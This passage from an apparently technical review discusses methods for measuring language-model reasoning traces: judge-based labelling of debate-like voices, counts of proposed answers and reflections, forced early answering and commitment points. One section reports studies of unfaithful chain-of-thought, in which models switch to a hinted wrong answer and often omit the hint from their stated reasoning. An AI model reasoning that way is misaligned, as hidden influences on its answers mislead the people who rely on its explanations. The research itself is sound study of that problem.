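Kim and colleagues already have material for a better test. For a training experiment, they used a language model to write solutions to 600 arithmetic problems, both as dialogues between two, three or four characters and as monologues. Without the character descriptions and speaker tags, these would be model-written texts with a known number of voices, from one to four. Single-author essays that raise and answer objections would be another useful control.

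The descriptions of each perspective have less support than the speaker counts do. The judge's estimates of how much expertise varied among speakers correlated at only 0.55 with estimates based on the speakers' real biographies. The debate test did not check the personality scores, so claims that a trace contains a cautious voice and a bold one rest mainly on the judge's reading.

### Evidence from changing the model

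Kim and colleagues also altered a model's activations to test whether conversational behaviour affects accuracy. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into thousands of components called features. They strengthened a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in a small version of DeepSeek-R1 as it worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles. In each puzzle, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target.

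Strengthening the surprise feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. As a control, Kim and colleagues strengthened randomly chosen features. Among these, conversational features improved accuracy by about 4 percentage points more than the others did, a difference far smaller than the gain from the surprise feature.

Gemini's counts of all four behaviours also went up when the surprise feature was stronger. This offers some support for the labels, since a measure of conversational behaviour should rise when that behaviour becomes more common. But strengthening the feature may have added expressions like "Oh!" and "Wait", which a judge could mistake for real disagreement. Having people label traces from before and after the change, without knowing which was which, would help to tell real disagreement from these expressions.

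The gain in accuracy doesn't show that the debates helped. The model also checked its results nearly six more times per trace, and the feature may affect accuracy in ways unrelated to dialogue.

In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues trained a small model on the same kind of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers in the right format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Questions and conflicts became more common in its traces, but reconciliation barely increased. If the judge's labels are right, a model can become much better at a task while resolutions of conflicts become hardly more common in its traces, so a low rate of stated resolutions is weak evidence that the reasoning is useless.

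### Three methods, three answers

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) tested how much a result can depend on the labelling method. The traces came from Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), in which 12 open-weight models answered multiple-choice questions containing a hint towards a wrong answer. One hint said that a professor favoured a certain option. Young kept the 10,276 cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and checked whether each trace acknowledged the hint.

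Young labelled every case in three ways. The simplest method used 38 keyword patterns. The second used the same patterns and sent the cases they missed to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

| Share of cases that acknowledge the hint | Keyword patterns | Patterns plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
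|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |

The overall rates from the panel and Claude Sonnet 4 differ by 13 percentage points, and the models rank in a different order. Qwen3.5-27B, which has the lowest convergence rate in Videnov's table, ranks first of 12 with the panel and seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.67, but with only 12 models the confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

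The panel could only raise the rate, because it never saw the cases that the patterns had accepted. Young also gave the panel no more than 4,000 characters of each trace. A similar limit would make convergence labels unreliable if it cut off the end of the trace, where a resolution is most likely to appear.

The 74.4% figure for the keyword patterns is less certain than the other two. It matches Young's results by model, but the results by type of hint imply about 82%, so at least one set of figures contains an error. The rates for the panel and for Claude Sonnet 4 are consistent across both breakdowns.

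Kappa between the panel method and Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.28 overall, but only 0.06 for hints that appealed to someone else's opinion, such as the professor's. In 883 of those 2,034 cases, the panel method found an acknowledgement and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while the reverse happened in only two. Random mistakes would have gone in both directions, so the two methods must have applied different standards.

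Young gives an example of a trace that mentions the professor's suggestion of B, analyses the chemistry, and states that the analysis also leads to B. The patterns accept the trace because it mentions the hint, but Claude Sonnet 4 rejects it because it presents the answer as the result of independent analysis. Both readings are reasonable, and without human labels Young can't tell which method is closer to human judgment. Human labels would help only if the codebook first specified whether a mention was enough.

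Anyone labeling traces for convergence faces the same kind of choice, between stated and implied resolutions. Two research teams could each apply their own rules perfectly and still publish very different convergence rates for the same traces.

### Reporting a range

Young recommends running at least two labelling methods of different strictness on the same data and reporting the range. Cost is no longer a strong reason to avoid this, since Claude Sonnet 4 labelled all 10,276 cases for $48.99, about half a cent each. At that price, labelling Videnov's roughly 20,000 counted rounds would cost about $100, though longer traces would cost more.

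A paper might report convergence as a range, from the rate that counts only stated resolutions to the rate that also counts implied ones, alongside the phrase list's result. For each figure, it should include the definition, the full phrase list or judge prompt, and the precision and recall from a human-labelled sample for each model. If the labelled sample is large enough, the paper should also report the corrected rates.

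Such a range is not a confidence interval, because all three methods can make the same mistakes, and the true rate may then lie outside the range. A badly designed method can also widen the range without adding information, so a method that agrees poorly with human readers should count less than one that agrees well.

The range also limits which comparisons the data can support. If one model has a higher rate than another under every reasonable labelling method, the difference probably isn't caused by the labelling. When the order of two models depends on the method, as it did for Qwen3.5-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B, the researcher should report both results and not rank the models.

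## Counting proposed answers and changes of mind

Labelling methods disagree about whether a debate ended in a decision partly because readers have to interpret the text. Identifying which answer a sentence proposes is usually easier. A researcher can record each answer proposed in a trace, then count the proposals, the distinct answers, and the switches, which are proposals that differ from the one just before. This method doesn't require assigning the text to voices.

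Two invented traces about the coin bet show how the counts differ. In trace A, the model writes "So I should bet 10. Wait, does the payout change that?" and keeps checking, proposing a bet of 10 eight times in total. Trace B reads: "I'll bet 20. Losing that would hurt, so I'll bet 5. That gains too little, so I'll bet 10."

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 8 | 3 |
| Distinct values | 1 | 3 |
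| Switches | 0 | 2 |
| Uses of "wait" | 7 | 0 |

A researcher who counted each "wait" as disagreement would rank trace A as more divided than trace B, although the model changes its answer only in trace B.

### Most traces contain a single answer

Cheng and colleagues applied this kind of count to three open models with 32 billion parameters each. Their definition of an answer proposal requires both an answer value and a plausible stopping point.

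A model judge finds the proposals in two passes. It first lists every answer value proposed in the trace, including values the reasoning model later rejects. A program then tags each sentence containing one of those values, and the judge picks out the tagged sentences that are proposals. For multiple-choice questions, the program searches for option letters. The judge is instructed to exclude bare arithmetic such as "180 + 24 = 204", but to accept a hedged guess if the reasoning model decides to go with it in the same sentence.

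Cheng and colleagues checked the judge against 541 proposals that they had marked by hand in 60 traces. Precision averaged 0.89, with 0.91 on mathematics and 0.87 on multiple-choice questions. Recall was 0.79 on mathematics and 0.91 on multiple-choice questions. By these figures, the true number of proposals in mathematics traces would be about 16% higher than the judge's count. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers refined the judge's instructions on the same 60 traces, all from one model.

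The five benchmarks were AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school arithmetic), OMEGA-500 (mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (general knowledge). Each model received up to 200 questions per benchmark and answered each one four times.

| | Olmo 3 32B | Qwen 3 32B | DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces | 3,202 | 3,197 | 3,025 |
| One distinct answer | 84.4% | 89.3% | 87.6% |
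| Average proposals in those traces | 8.6 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| Two distinct answers | 11.7% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Average proposals in those traces | 16.8 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| Three or more distinct answers | 3.8% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Average proposals in those traces | 26.6 | 23.5 | 16.7 |

Even in traces with several distinct answers, most proposals repeat an earlier answer. Olmo's traces with two distinct answers averaged about 17 proposals. The table doesn't show whether the model switched answers once or many times in such a trace.

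Cheng and colleagues kept only traces that reached a final answer within the token limit, and about 5% of the traces are missing from the table. The missing traces may well switch between answers more often than the rest. But even if all of them contained several answers, the share of traces with a single answer would fall only from 87% to about 83%.

### Confirmatory and corrective reflection

A repeated answer could be right or wrong. With an answer key, a researcher can also tell whether a change improved matters. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, did this for eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, with 3,427 traces per model. They called the text between one candidate answer and the next a reflection, and sorted reflections into five types:

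| Earlier answer | Next answer | Name |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | confirmatory |
| wrong | same wrong answer | confirmatory |
| wrong | correct | corrective |
| wrong | different wrong answer | – |
| correct | wrong | – |

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones mostly made up less than 2%. The pattern held across models and benchmarks.

People who checked 426 of the extracted candidates judged 94% of them correct, though this doesn't show how many candidates the extractor missed. Kang and colleagues also defined a candidate answer more loosely than Cheng and colleagues. They counted "So the answer is 5?" as one, so the two projects' counts per trace aren't comparable.

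A percentage of reflections pooled across traces gives the most weight to the traces that repeat themselves the most. Traces A and B together contain nine reflections, seven of which (78%) leave the bet unchanged. Calculating the percentage for each trace and then averaging the two gives 50%.

The choice of denominator also makes corrections look less important than they are. Between the first candidate answer and the final one, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 3.4 to 8.6 points on Olympiad Bench, a set of olympiad-level problems. The largest gain was for Magistral Small, which gave about 6.2 candidate answers per trace and so had about 5.2 reflections. A gain of 8.6 points is 8.6 extra correct answers per 100 traces, or per 520 reflections, which is a net correction in about 1.7% of reflections. A corrective share below 2% is therefore compatible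 with a sizeable improvement. Some of the gain may come from extraction errors, since a misread first answer would look like a mistake that the model later fixed.

Models also rechecked more on easier problems. Qwen3-8B averaged 6.9 candidate answers per trace on the relatively easy Math500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025. A dissent score that counted checks would therefore be higher on the easier problems.

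### "Wait" usually opens a check

Cheng and colleagues also recorded the word that followed each proposal. After a proposal in the middle of a trace, the next word was one of seven backtracking words, such as "wait", "but" or "hmm", 52% to 62% of the time, depending on the model. After the final proposal, this happened less than 2% of the time. The 52% to 62% figures pool results across benchmarks, and the rate ranged from about 40% on GSM8K to between 67% and 78% on AIME.

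In the table above, a typical Olmo trace with one distinct answer has between seven and eight proposals before the last. If backtracking words follow 61% of them, a dissent count based on a phrase list will include four or five apparent objections, even though the model never proposes a different answer.

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, needed a word that marks a change of approach so they could split traces into steps. They chose "alternatively" because they found "wait" too frequent and ambiguous.

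This also affects convergence rates. Videnov's detector treats "but wait" as the start of a debate. Suppose a model gives an answer, writes "but wait", repeats the calculation and ends with "Yes, that's right." The detector would record an unresolved debate because the last sentence contains none of the printed resolution phrases, even though the model had an answer before it wrote "but wait". Videnov's traces come from gambling games, so the mathematics results can't show how many of their unresolved debates are checks of this kind. Recording the bets proposed in those traces would show how many are.

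A trace that proposes only one answer can still contain disagreement. The model may raise a serious objection, or consider a rival answer in a hedged sentence without proposing it. Counts of distinct answers and switches measure changes of position, so objections need a separate count.

### Changes of strategy

A model can also change its method and reach the same answer, for instance by switching from factoring an equation to using a formula. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro looked for such shifts in over a million traces, mostly from small models at different stages of reinforcement learning. A shift had to include both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a material revision, such as a new method or a rejected hypothesis. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the revision was real.

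Shifts occurred in about 6.3% of traces. The models wrote much less than those in the other two projects, with a cap of 750 tokens on mathematics, so they had fewer chances to change course.

| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
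| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour puzzles | 14.3% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

For the smallest model, pooled accuracy was 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without. That gap is misleading because more than four-fifths of the model's shifted traces come from Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle it almost never solved. On crosswords, accuracy was higher with a shift, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared attempts at the same clue.

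The mathematics result is firmer. The smallest model's raw gap of 18 percentage points shrank to about 8 in comparisons between attempts at the same problem. Much of the raw gap therefore arose because shifts are more common on hard problems. The remaining 8 points don't show that shifts cause errors, because a model may be more likely to abandon an approach that is already failing.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with three detectors. The words-only detector flags any trace that contains a cue. The model judge also requires a material revision. The formal criterion compares successive versions of a model during training, and requires that earlier versions nearly always failed the problem, that they rarely shifted on it, and that traces with a shift now do better than the average trace. These are the results for the smallest model on mathematics:

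| Detector | Traces flagged | Accuracy of flagged traces | Accuracy of other traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 1.20% | 26.1% | 30.1% |
| Model judge | 0.30% | 16.2% | 30.1% |
| Formal criterion | 0.08% | 2.2% | 30.1% |

The words-only detector flagged four times as many traces as the judge, which suggests that about three-quarters of the traces with a cue word contained no real change of strategy. The accuracy gap also ranges from 4 to 28 points, depending on the detector.

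The rates are doubtful. Elsewhere, the same paper reports that the judge found shifts in 2.2% of this model's mathematics traces at the same temperature, about seven times the rate in this comparison. That also exceeds the words-only rate of 1.20%, which should be impossible if the judge accepts only traces with a cue. In the formal row, the third condition requires at least one shifted attempt out of eight per problem to be correct, so the accuracy of flagged traces could hardly be below 12.5%. The published accuracy is 2.2%, which suggests that the comparison left that condition out.

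The judge, GPT-4o, was checked against human annotators on only 20 traces. It agreed well with their majority vote (a kappa of 0.79), but the annotators agreed with one another much less (0.42).

### Changing how confident the model is

If rechecking rarely changes the answer, something else must determine when a model stops. Cheng and colleagues tested whether confidence does. After each proposed answer, they prompted the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They then took the difference between the model's average activations at high-confidence and low-confidence proposals, much as Yan and colleagues did with reflection steps. They could add this difference, called a "direction", to the model's activations or subtract it from them while the model was writing.

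Adding the direction at a proposal made the next word 22 to 34 percentage points less likely to be a backtracking word, depending on the model. Subtracting it made a backtracking word 36 to 42 points more likely. When the researchers kept adding the direction after a mid-trace proposal, the models made about 4.2 fewer further proposals and wrote about 1,300 fewer tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Subtracting it led to about 4.8 more proposals and 2,500 more tokens.

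In one of their examples, Olmo proposes 107 as the answer to a competition problem and immediately considers whether a smaller number would work. With the direction added, it writes "So I'll go with 107" and stops. The answer is the same, but only the second version contains "so I'll", one of Videnov's resolution phrases. A phrase-based convergence rate can therefore rise because a model has become more confident, even if its answer hasn't changed.

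Confidence only partly explains which proposal is the last. The ratings correlated only weakly with whether a proposal was the last (0.15, where 1 is perfect), and in some traces the model gave up after a long search and settled for an answer. The experiment also shows only that the direction can control backtracking. Finding out whether models normally rely on it would require other tests of their internal state.

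### Checks that change nothing can still be useful

Checking can be useful even when it rarely leads to a correction. A second calculation that gives the same result is a reason to trust the first, and a model can't predict which check will find an error. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Whether saving those tokens justifies the loss of accuracy depends on how serious a wrong answer would be.

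Training on confirmatory reflections also helped. Kang and colleagues built training sets from correct traces, cutting them off after one to six candidate answers and keeping the total number of tokens in each set the same. They trained two models on these sets. Models trained on the longest traces scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and nearly all of that gain came from better first answers.

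Asking models to reconsider their first attempt has had mixed results. In D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's experiments, it raised mathematics accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered it by 4 points for Llama 3.1-8B. Part of the gains could come from just having a second attempt.

Rechecking can also entrench a mistake or replace a right answer with a wrong one. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found that models tended to be more confident in a predicted answer the more often the trace mentioned it, even when the answer was wrong. Liao and colleagues started models off with a correct worked solution with only the resulting number changed, followed by the word "alternatively". One small DeepSeek model then reached the right answer 28.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% when the number was correct.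 According to earlier work summarised in *Know When to Stop* (2026), in over 67% of cases where longer reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model explicitly reconsidered before abandoning its approach.

### Decisions without a short answer

Recommendations about whether a hospital should postpone a software upgrade are harder for a program to compare than bets. Before counting answers to such questions, the researcher needs a list of positions, such as "postpone", "proceed" and "try it in one department first", with a category for anything else. Readers or a model judge then assign each proposal to a position, and the researcher counts the proposals and changes of mind as before.

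The codebook also has to define when a refinement becomes a new position. Moving from a one-week delay to a two-week delay, or from a bet of 10 to a bet of 11, could count as either. Counting once with broad categories and once with narrow ones shows how much this choice affects the results.

Positions need to be recorded directly, because the similarity of two passages doesn't reliably show whether they take the same position. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined 71 pairs of responses in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning in those pairs was 96% as similar as in pairs with matching answers, so a similarity score would have missed most of the reversals.

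Without an answer key, the five types of reflection reduce to two: those that keep the position and those that change it. Someone has to compare the results to find out whether a change was an improvement. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), which tests a method for making models revise their responses to fit written principles, separates how often a model revises from how good the revision is. It compares two methods only on prompts where both led to a revision, and the newer method's responses won 55% to 83% of those comparisons, depending on the model. A researcher studying decisions could similarly show readers the first and last positions in a trace, in random order and with the supporting arguments, and ask which is better.

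Open decisions will also produce more traces with no proposals. The original betting trace has none under a strict reading. Recording zero switches for it would make the model look steady when the method has found nothing to compare, so traces without proposals need a separate count. Readers can label sentences that lean towards an option without proposing it. In the betting trace, that would capture the move from considering 20 to favouring 10, though it requires some of the interpretation that counting proposals was meant to avoid.

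## Forcing an answer partway through the trace

Cutting a trace short and making the model answer works even if the trace contains no proposals, as in the original betting trace. Counting proposals is uninformative for such traces.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced this method as "early answering" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Their model wrote only about four sentences per question. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Traces can now run to hundreds of sentences, but the procedure has hardly changed.

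### The procedure

1. Split the trace into sentences.
2. Give the model the original question and the first i sentences of the trace, starting with i = 0, which means no reasoning at all.
3. Close the thinking with the marker the model normally uses.
4. Add a phrase that demands an answer. Scalena and colleagues used "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by an opened answer box.
5. Let the model write a few dozen tokens, taking the most probable token each time.
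6. Record the answer and its probability.
7. Repeat for every i, and plot both against the share of the trace the model has seen.

The researcher also needs a rule for when two answers are the same. Scalena and colleagues used a symbolic mathematics program, so 3/2 and 1.5 counted as the same answer.

Probabilities are harder to interpret when an answer takes several tokens. A model's final answer might be 49, while at an earlier cut it is about to write 420. If both answers start with the token "4", the probability of that token at the earlier cut will overstate the model's support for 49. Scalena and colleagues discarded traces with such collisions, which were about 9% of the total but 57% for one model on competition mathematics. When the possible answers are known in advance, the researcher can score each one directly, as Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) did in *The Image Still Has a Say*, a study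 of multiple-choice questions about images. For the coin bet, that would mean scoring every permitted stake.

Cutting a 300-sentence trace before the first sentence and after every sentence requires 301 forced answers. Each is short, and the model can reuse its stored computation for the text before the cut, but many researchers still cut less often. *Concise-9B* cut every 2,048 tokens, so its shortest traces received no forced answer and counted as settling at the end. Wide spacing can also miss brief changes. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) looked for traces in which a model held a correct answer early but finished with a wrong one. Among 240 traces, they found five when they cut every 512 tokens and seven when they cut every 256.

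Plots that average many traces by token count can mislead, because traces for easy questions finish early and drop out of the average. For a small DeepSeek model, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Answers in the traces that were still running improved by 8.5 points, but losing the finished traces, most of which were correct, lowered the average by 16.8. Plotting accuracy against the fraction of each trace completed avoids this, because every trace contributes at every point.

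### Three definitions of the point of decision

Suppose a model writes nine sentences about the coin bet and finally stakes 10. The table shows invented examples of the answers it gives when forced to answer at ten cuts, including one before the first sentence. Confidence is the probability of the answer the model gives at that cut.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
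| Forced answer | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Confidence | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Three published ways of locating the decision give three different places:

| Definition | Sentence | Share of the trace after it |
|---|---|---|
| First match: the first cut that gives the final answer | 1 | 89% |
| Commitment point: the earliest cut after which the answer never changes | 4 | 56% |
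| Largest jump: the sentence that raises confidence most | 7 | 22% |

A researcher who treated everything after the decision as performative could therefore report 89%, 56% or 22% for the same trace.

Parekh and Goyal use the first match, but compare against the correct answer instead of the final one. Under a first-match definition, a lucky guess can count as a decision. A model split evenly between 10 and 20 will match its final answer at the first cut about half the time.

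Pan and colleagues use the commitment point, but check it at only five places from the start of the trace to the end. In 33.8% of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered wrongly, it had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint. A single odd result can shift the commitment point. If the forced answer after sentence 8 in the table had been 20, the commitment point would have moved from sentence 4 to sentence 9.

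Scalena and colleagues use the largest jump in confidence. Some sentence always has the largest jump, even if confidence rises steadily, so its position means little unless the researcher also reports how much larger that jump is than the others.

### Scalena and colleagues' commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. With pᵢ as the model's confidence after i of n sentences, they calculate:

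Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

i* = the sentence i with the largest Δᵢ

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

The threshold τ lies halfway between the model's confidence without reasoning and its confidence after the whole trace. It divides the cuts into three stages:

- No-guess: confidence is at or below τ.
- Mid-guess: confidence is above τ, but the answer differs from the final one.
- Final-guess: confidence is above τ, and the answer matches the final one.

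In the invented trace, τ is 0.40 + ½(0.96 − 0.40), or 0.68. The model is at the mid-guess stage after sentence 2, when its top answer is a bet of 20, and at the final-guess stage from sentence 7 onward. All the other cuts are no-guesses, including those after sentences 4 to 6, where the answer is already 10.

The paper defines confidence in two ways. The main text uses the probability of the model's top answer at each point, while an appendix uses the probability of the first token of the final answer. The difference matters when a model becomes confident in an answer it later drops. If confidence in 20 had reached 0.80 after sentence 2, the largest jump would be at that sentence under the main text's definition. It could not be there under the appendix's definition, because the probability of 10, the final answer, fell at that sentence.

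Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-26B on two sets of mathematics problems, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on one of the mathematics sets, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so most of these traces had one clear turning point. The position of the turning point depended more on the model than on the task. It came after 13 to 23% of the tokens for gemma-4-26B and after 43 to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

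The mid-guesses suggest that the model often uses the text before the boundary to work out its answer. On the same problems, gpt-oss-20b's traces with a mid-guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without one. Separate traces for the same question also tended to have the same mid-guesses, which would be unlikely if forcing an answer produced them at random.

### Corrupting the numbers

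Scalena and colleagues tested the two sides of the boundary by changing some numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition problems, each by 1 to 5, and then forcing an answer. In one condition, they kept the whole trace and changed numbers after the boundary. In the other, they cut the trace at the boundary and changed numbers in the part before it.

| Numbers changed | Answer survives, changes before the boundary | Answer survives, changes after the boundary |
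|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The gap is large, but the two conditions differ in more than the location of the errors. A model with errors after the boundary still has the intact reasoning that led to its answer. A model with errors before the boundary has no later text, so it can't use a restatement or check that might have exposed the errors. Corrupting the early part while keeping the later text would make a fairer comparison.

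The 72% figure also counts against the claim that the later text has little or no influence. When half of the numbers in that text were wrong, the answer changed in 28% of runs. The text can therefore affect the answer even if the model doesn't need it to reach one.

### The probe results

Scalena and colleagues also trained probes to predict the three stages from a model's activations. On mathematics problems held out from training, the probe for gpt-oss-20b detected the boundary in 92% of traces and predicted it too early in 6%. Stopping at the first final-guess prediction saved 39% of the tokens and kept 89% of the model's usual accuracy. Waiting for five such predictions in a row saved 26% of the tokens and kept 98% of the accuracy.

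For gemma-4-26B, the main results give a 62% detection rate on these problems, with 25% of boundaries missed, but the appendix gives 95% and no misses for the selected probe. Scalena and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also trained their probes on labels from forced answers, so the probes can repeat any errors in that method and aren't an independent check on it.

### Traces excluded from the analysis

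Scalena and colleagues dropped all traces for questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning. They also dropped traces in which the probability of the correct answer rose by less than 0.5 between no reasoning and the full trace.

Excluding questions the model could answer immediately removes the clearest cases of performative reasoning and makes the model appear to decide later than it does. Suppose that in 60 of 100 traces the model has the right answer before it starts writing, and in the other 40 it decides halfway through. The average decision point is 20% of the way through the trace, but it rises to 50% once the 60 are excluded. The effect could be large in practice, since dropping every question on which reasoning left the answer unchanged would remove two-thirds of the questions in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*.

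Requiring a rise of 0.5 removes traces that stay uncertain to the end and most of those that end on a wrong answer. These traces are the least likely to have a sharp boundary. The results therefore describe questions on which reasoning turned a wrong answer into a confident right one. They can't be used to estimate what share of all reasoning is performative, or how often a model finishes without committing to an answer.

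### Early convergence and unsafe stopping

If a model's answer settles before its trace ends, stopping early could save tokens. Liu and Wang (2025) tested early stopping with five open models on five benchmarks in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*. One of their methods stops the trace once successive forced answers agree. On NaturalQuestions, a set of factual questions, this method saved over 40% of tokens and improved accuracy.

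The same idea worked much less well on harder problems. *Concise-9B* found that 54% of Qwen3.5-9B's thinking tokens on a hard set came after the commitment point. Stopping each trace there would have preserved every answer, but a researcher can find that point only by looking back from the end of the trace. A program that stopped as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed lost 9.2 points of accuracy, because the model often repeated an answer for a while and then revised it.

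In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) searched for a safe rule of this kind by testing 3,520 variants on competition-style mathematics. The variants differed in how many recent answers the rule inspected and how many of them had to match. None met any of the three standards set before the test, the loosest of which allowed accuracy to fall by 3.5 points if the rule saved 30% of tokens.

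In 1,477 of one DeepSeek model's 1,500 traces, three consecutive forced answers agreed at some point without any sign of hedging. The first answer to pass this test was correct only 50.5% of the time, whereas the finished traces were correct 90.7% of the time. On one problem, the model gave 37 when forced to answer at ten consecutive points, then later reached the correct answer, 46.

Requiring longer agreement reduced these errors but eliminated the token savings. With 12 matching answers required, the rule still stopped the model 216 times on an answer it would later have dropped. In 155 of those cases, the model would have gone on to the right answer. Stopping prevented the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one in only 16. A rule based on the model's confidence in a trial answer did much better. It saved 28% of tokens and lowered the score by 0.33 points.

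These results don't contradict Liu and Wang's success on factual questions, since Mo and colleagues tested only mathematics. Boppana and colleagues saw a similar contrast between recall questions and hard science.

As in the maze study, explicit statements of the answer came well after the forced answers had settled. *Concise-9B* searched for phrases such as "the answer is" and marked the first such statement after which all the others matched the final answer. 5 to 11% of thinking tokens came after that statement, compared with 41 to 64% after the commitment point.

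### Late commitment in addition problems

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that models committed to an answer much later. The paper tested three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on adding four- and six-digit numbers. Dalton forced each stage to answer partway through its own traces and those of the other two, and counted an answer as settled at a cut only if it was correct there and at every later cut.

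| Position in the reasoning | Traces with a settled correct answer |
|---|---|
| Halfway | 0 to 18.8% |
| 80% | 0 to 44.4% |
| End | 40.0 to 84.4% |

The ranges cover the different combinations of writer, reader and problem length. The figures at the end are well below 100% partly because Dalton kept traces whose final answers were wrong.

The models could often do the sums without any reasoning. In a related test on 100 shorter problems, two of the training stages scored 98% and 99% with no trace. When Dalton gave them two-thirds of a trace, they scored 17 to 22%, and with the complete trace they scored 89 to 96%.

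On data like these, the first match would put most decisions before the first sentence, while the commitment point would put them near the end. Scalena and colleagues' filter would have removed nearly all the problems, because the models could answer them immediately.

It's also unclear that the models had changed their conclusions. A trace cut off after "write down 0, carry over 1" ends on a partial result, and Dalton suggests that such text can push the model towards an intermediate number even if the model still has the information it needs for the total. Some of the late commitment may therefore come from where the trace was cut.

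### When the demand creates the answer

A model can give an answer, whether forced or final, even when it has no preference. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their phrase pushes the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) warns that asking for only the answer may also change how the model processes the question.

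Mo and colleagues demanded an answer at the same point in a trace using two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a trace and 16% of the time in the final third. Many early forced answers therefore depend on the wording of the demand, while later ones are more reliable.

Two people also labelled 134 cases in which the forced answers agreed on a wrong value. They judged that the model had settled on that value in only 24.6% of cases. In 56.7% it had not settled on anything, and in the remaining 18.7% the answer came from the output format.

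The researcher can therefore use two wordings as a simple control, treating an answer as settled only where both produce it and reporting how far the commitment point moves between them. Recording confidence also helps because it reveals weak preferences, such as the one for 10 after sentences 4 to 6 of the invented trace.

A control that takes more compute is to let the model continue normally from the cut several times and check its final answers. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods at 90 places where a model held a correct answer, by inserting a sentence claiming that it had made an error and that a wrong value was correct. Forced answers immediately after this false hint were correct only 32.2% of the time, and 64.4% of them repeated the wrong value. But the disturbance was brief and hardly affected the final answer, which was correct 93.6% of the time when the model could continue,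 compared with 94.4% without the hint.

Without a hint, the two methods agreed much better. Zhou and colleagues took 379 places where a forced answer was correct and continued each trace four times. At 348 of them, all four continuations kept the correct answer.

Agreement among continuations, however, measures how predictable the final answer is, which is slightly different from whether the model already has one. For example, when a model has only just read an easy sum, every continuation may end at the same total although the model has not yet worked it out. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) used this method on three models and found that, in the typical trace, the first point at which 90% of continuations reached the original answer was 40 to 80% of the way through, depending on the model and the version of the task.

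Continuing four times from each of 300 cuts would require generating 1,200 partial traces. A researcher can avoid most of that computation by continuing only from a few cuts on either side of the apparent commitment point.

### When cutting the text changes the answer

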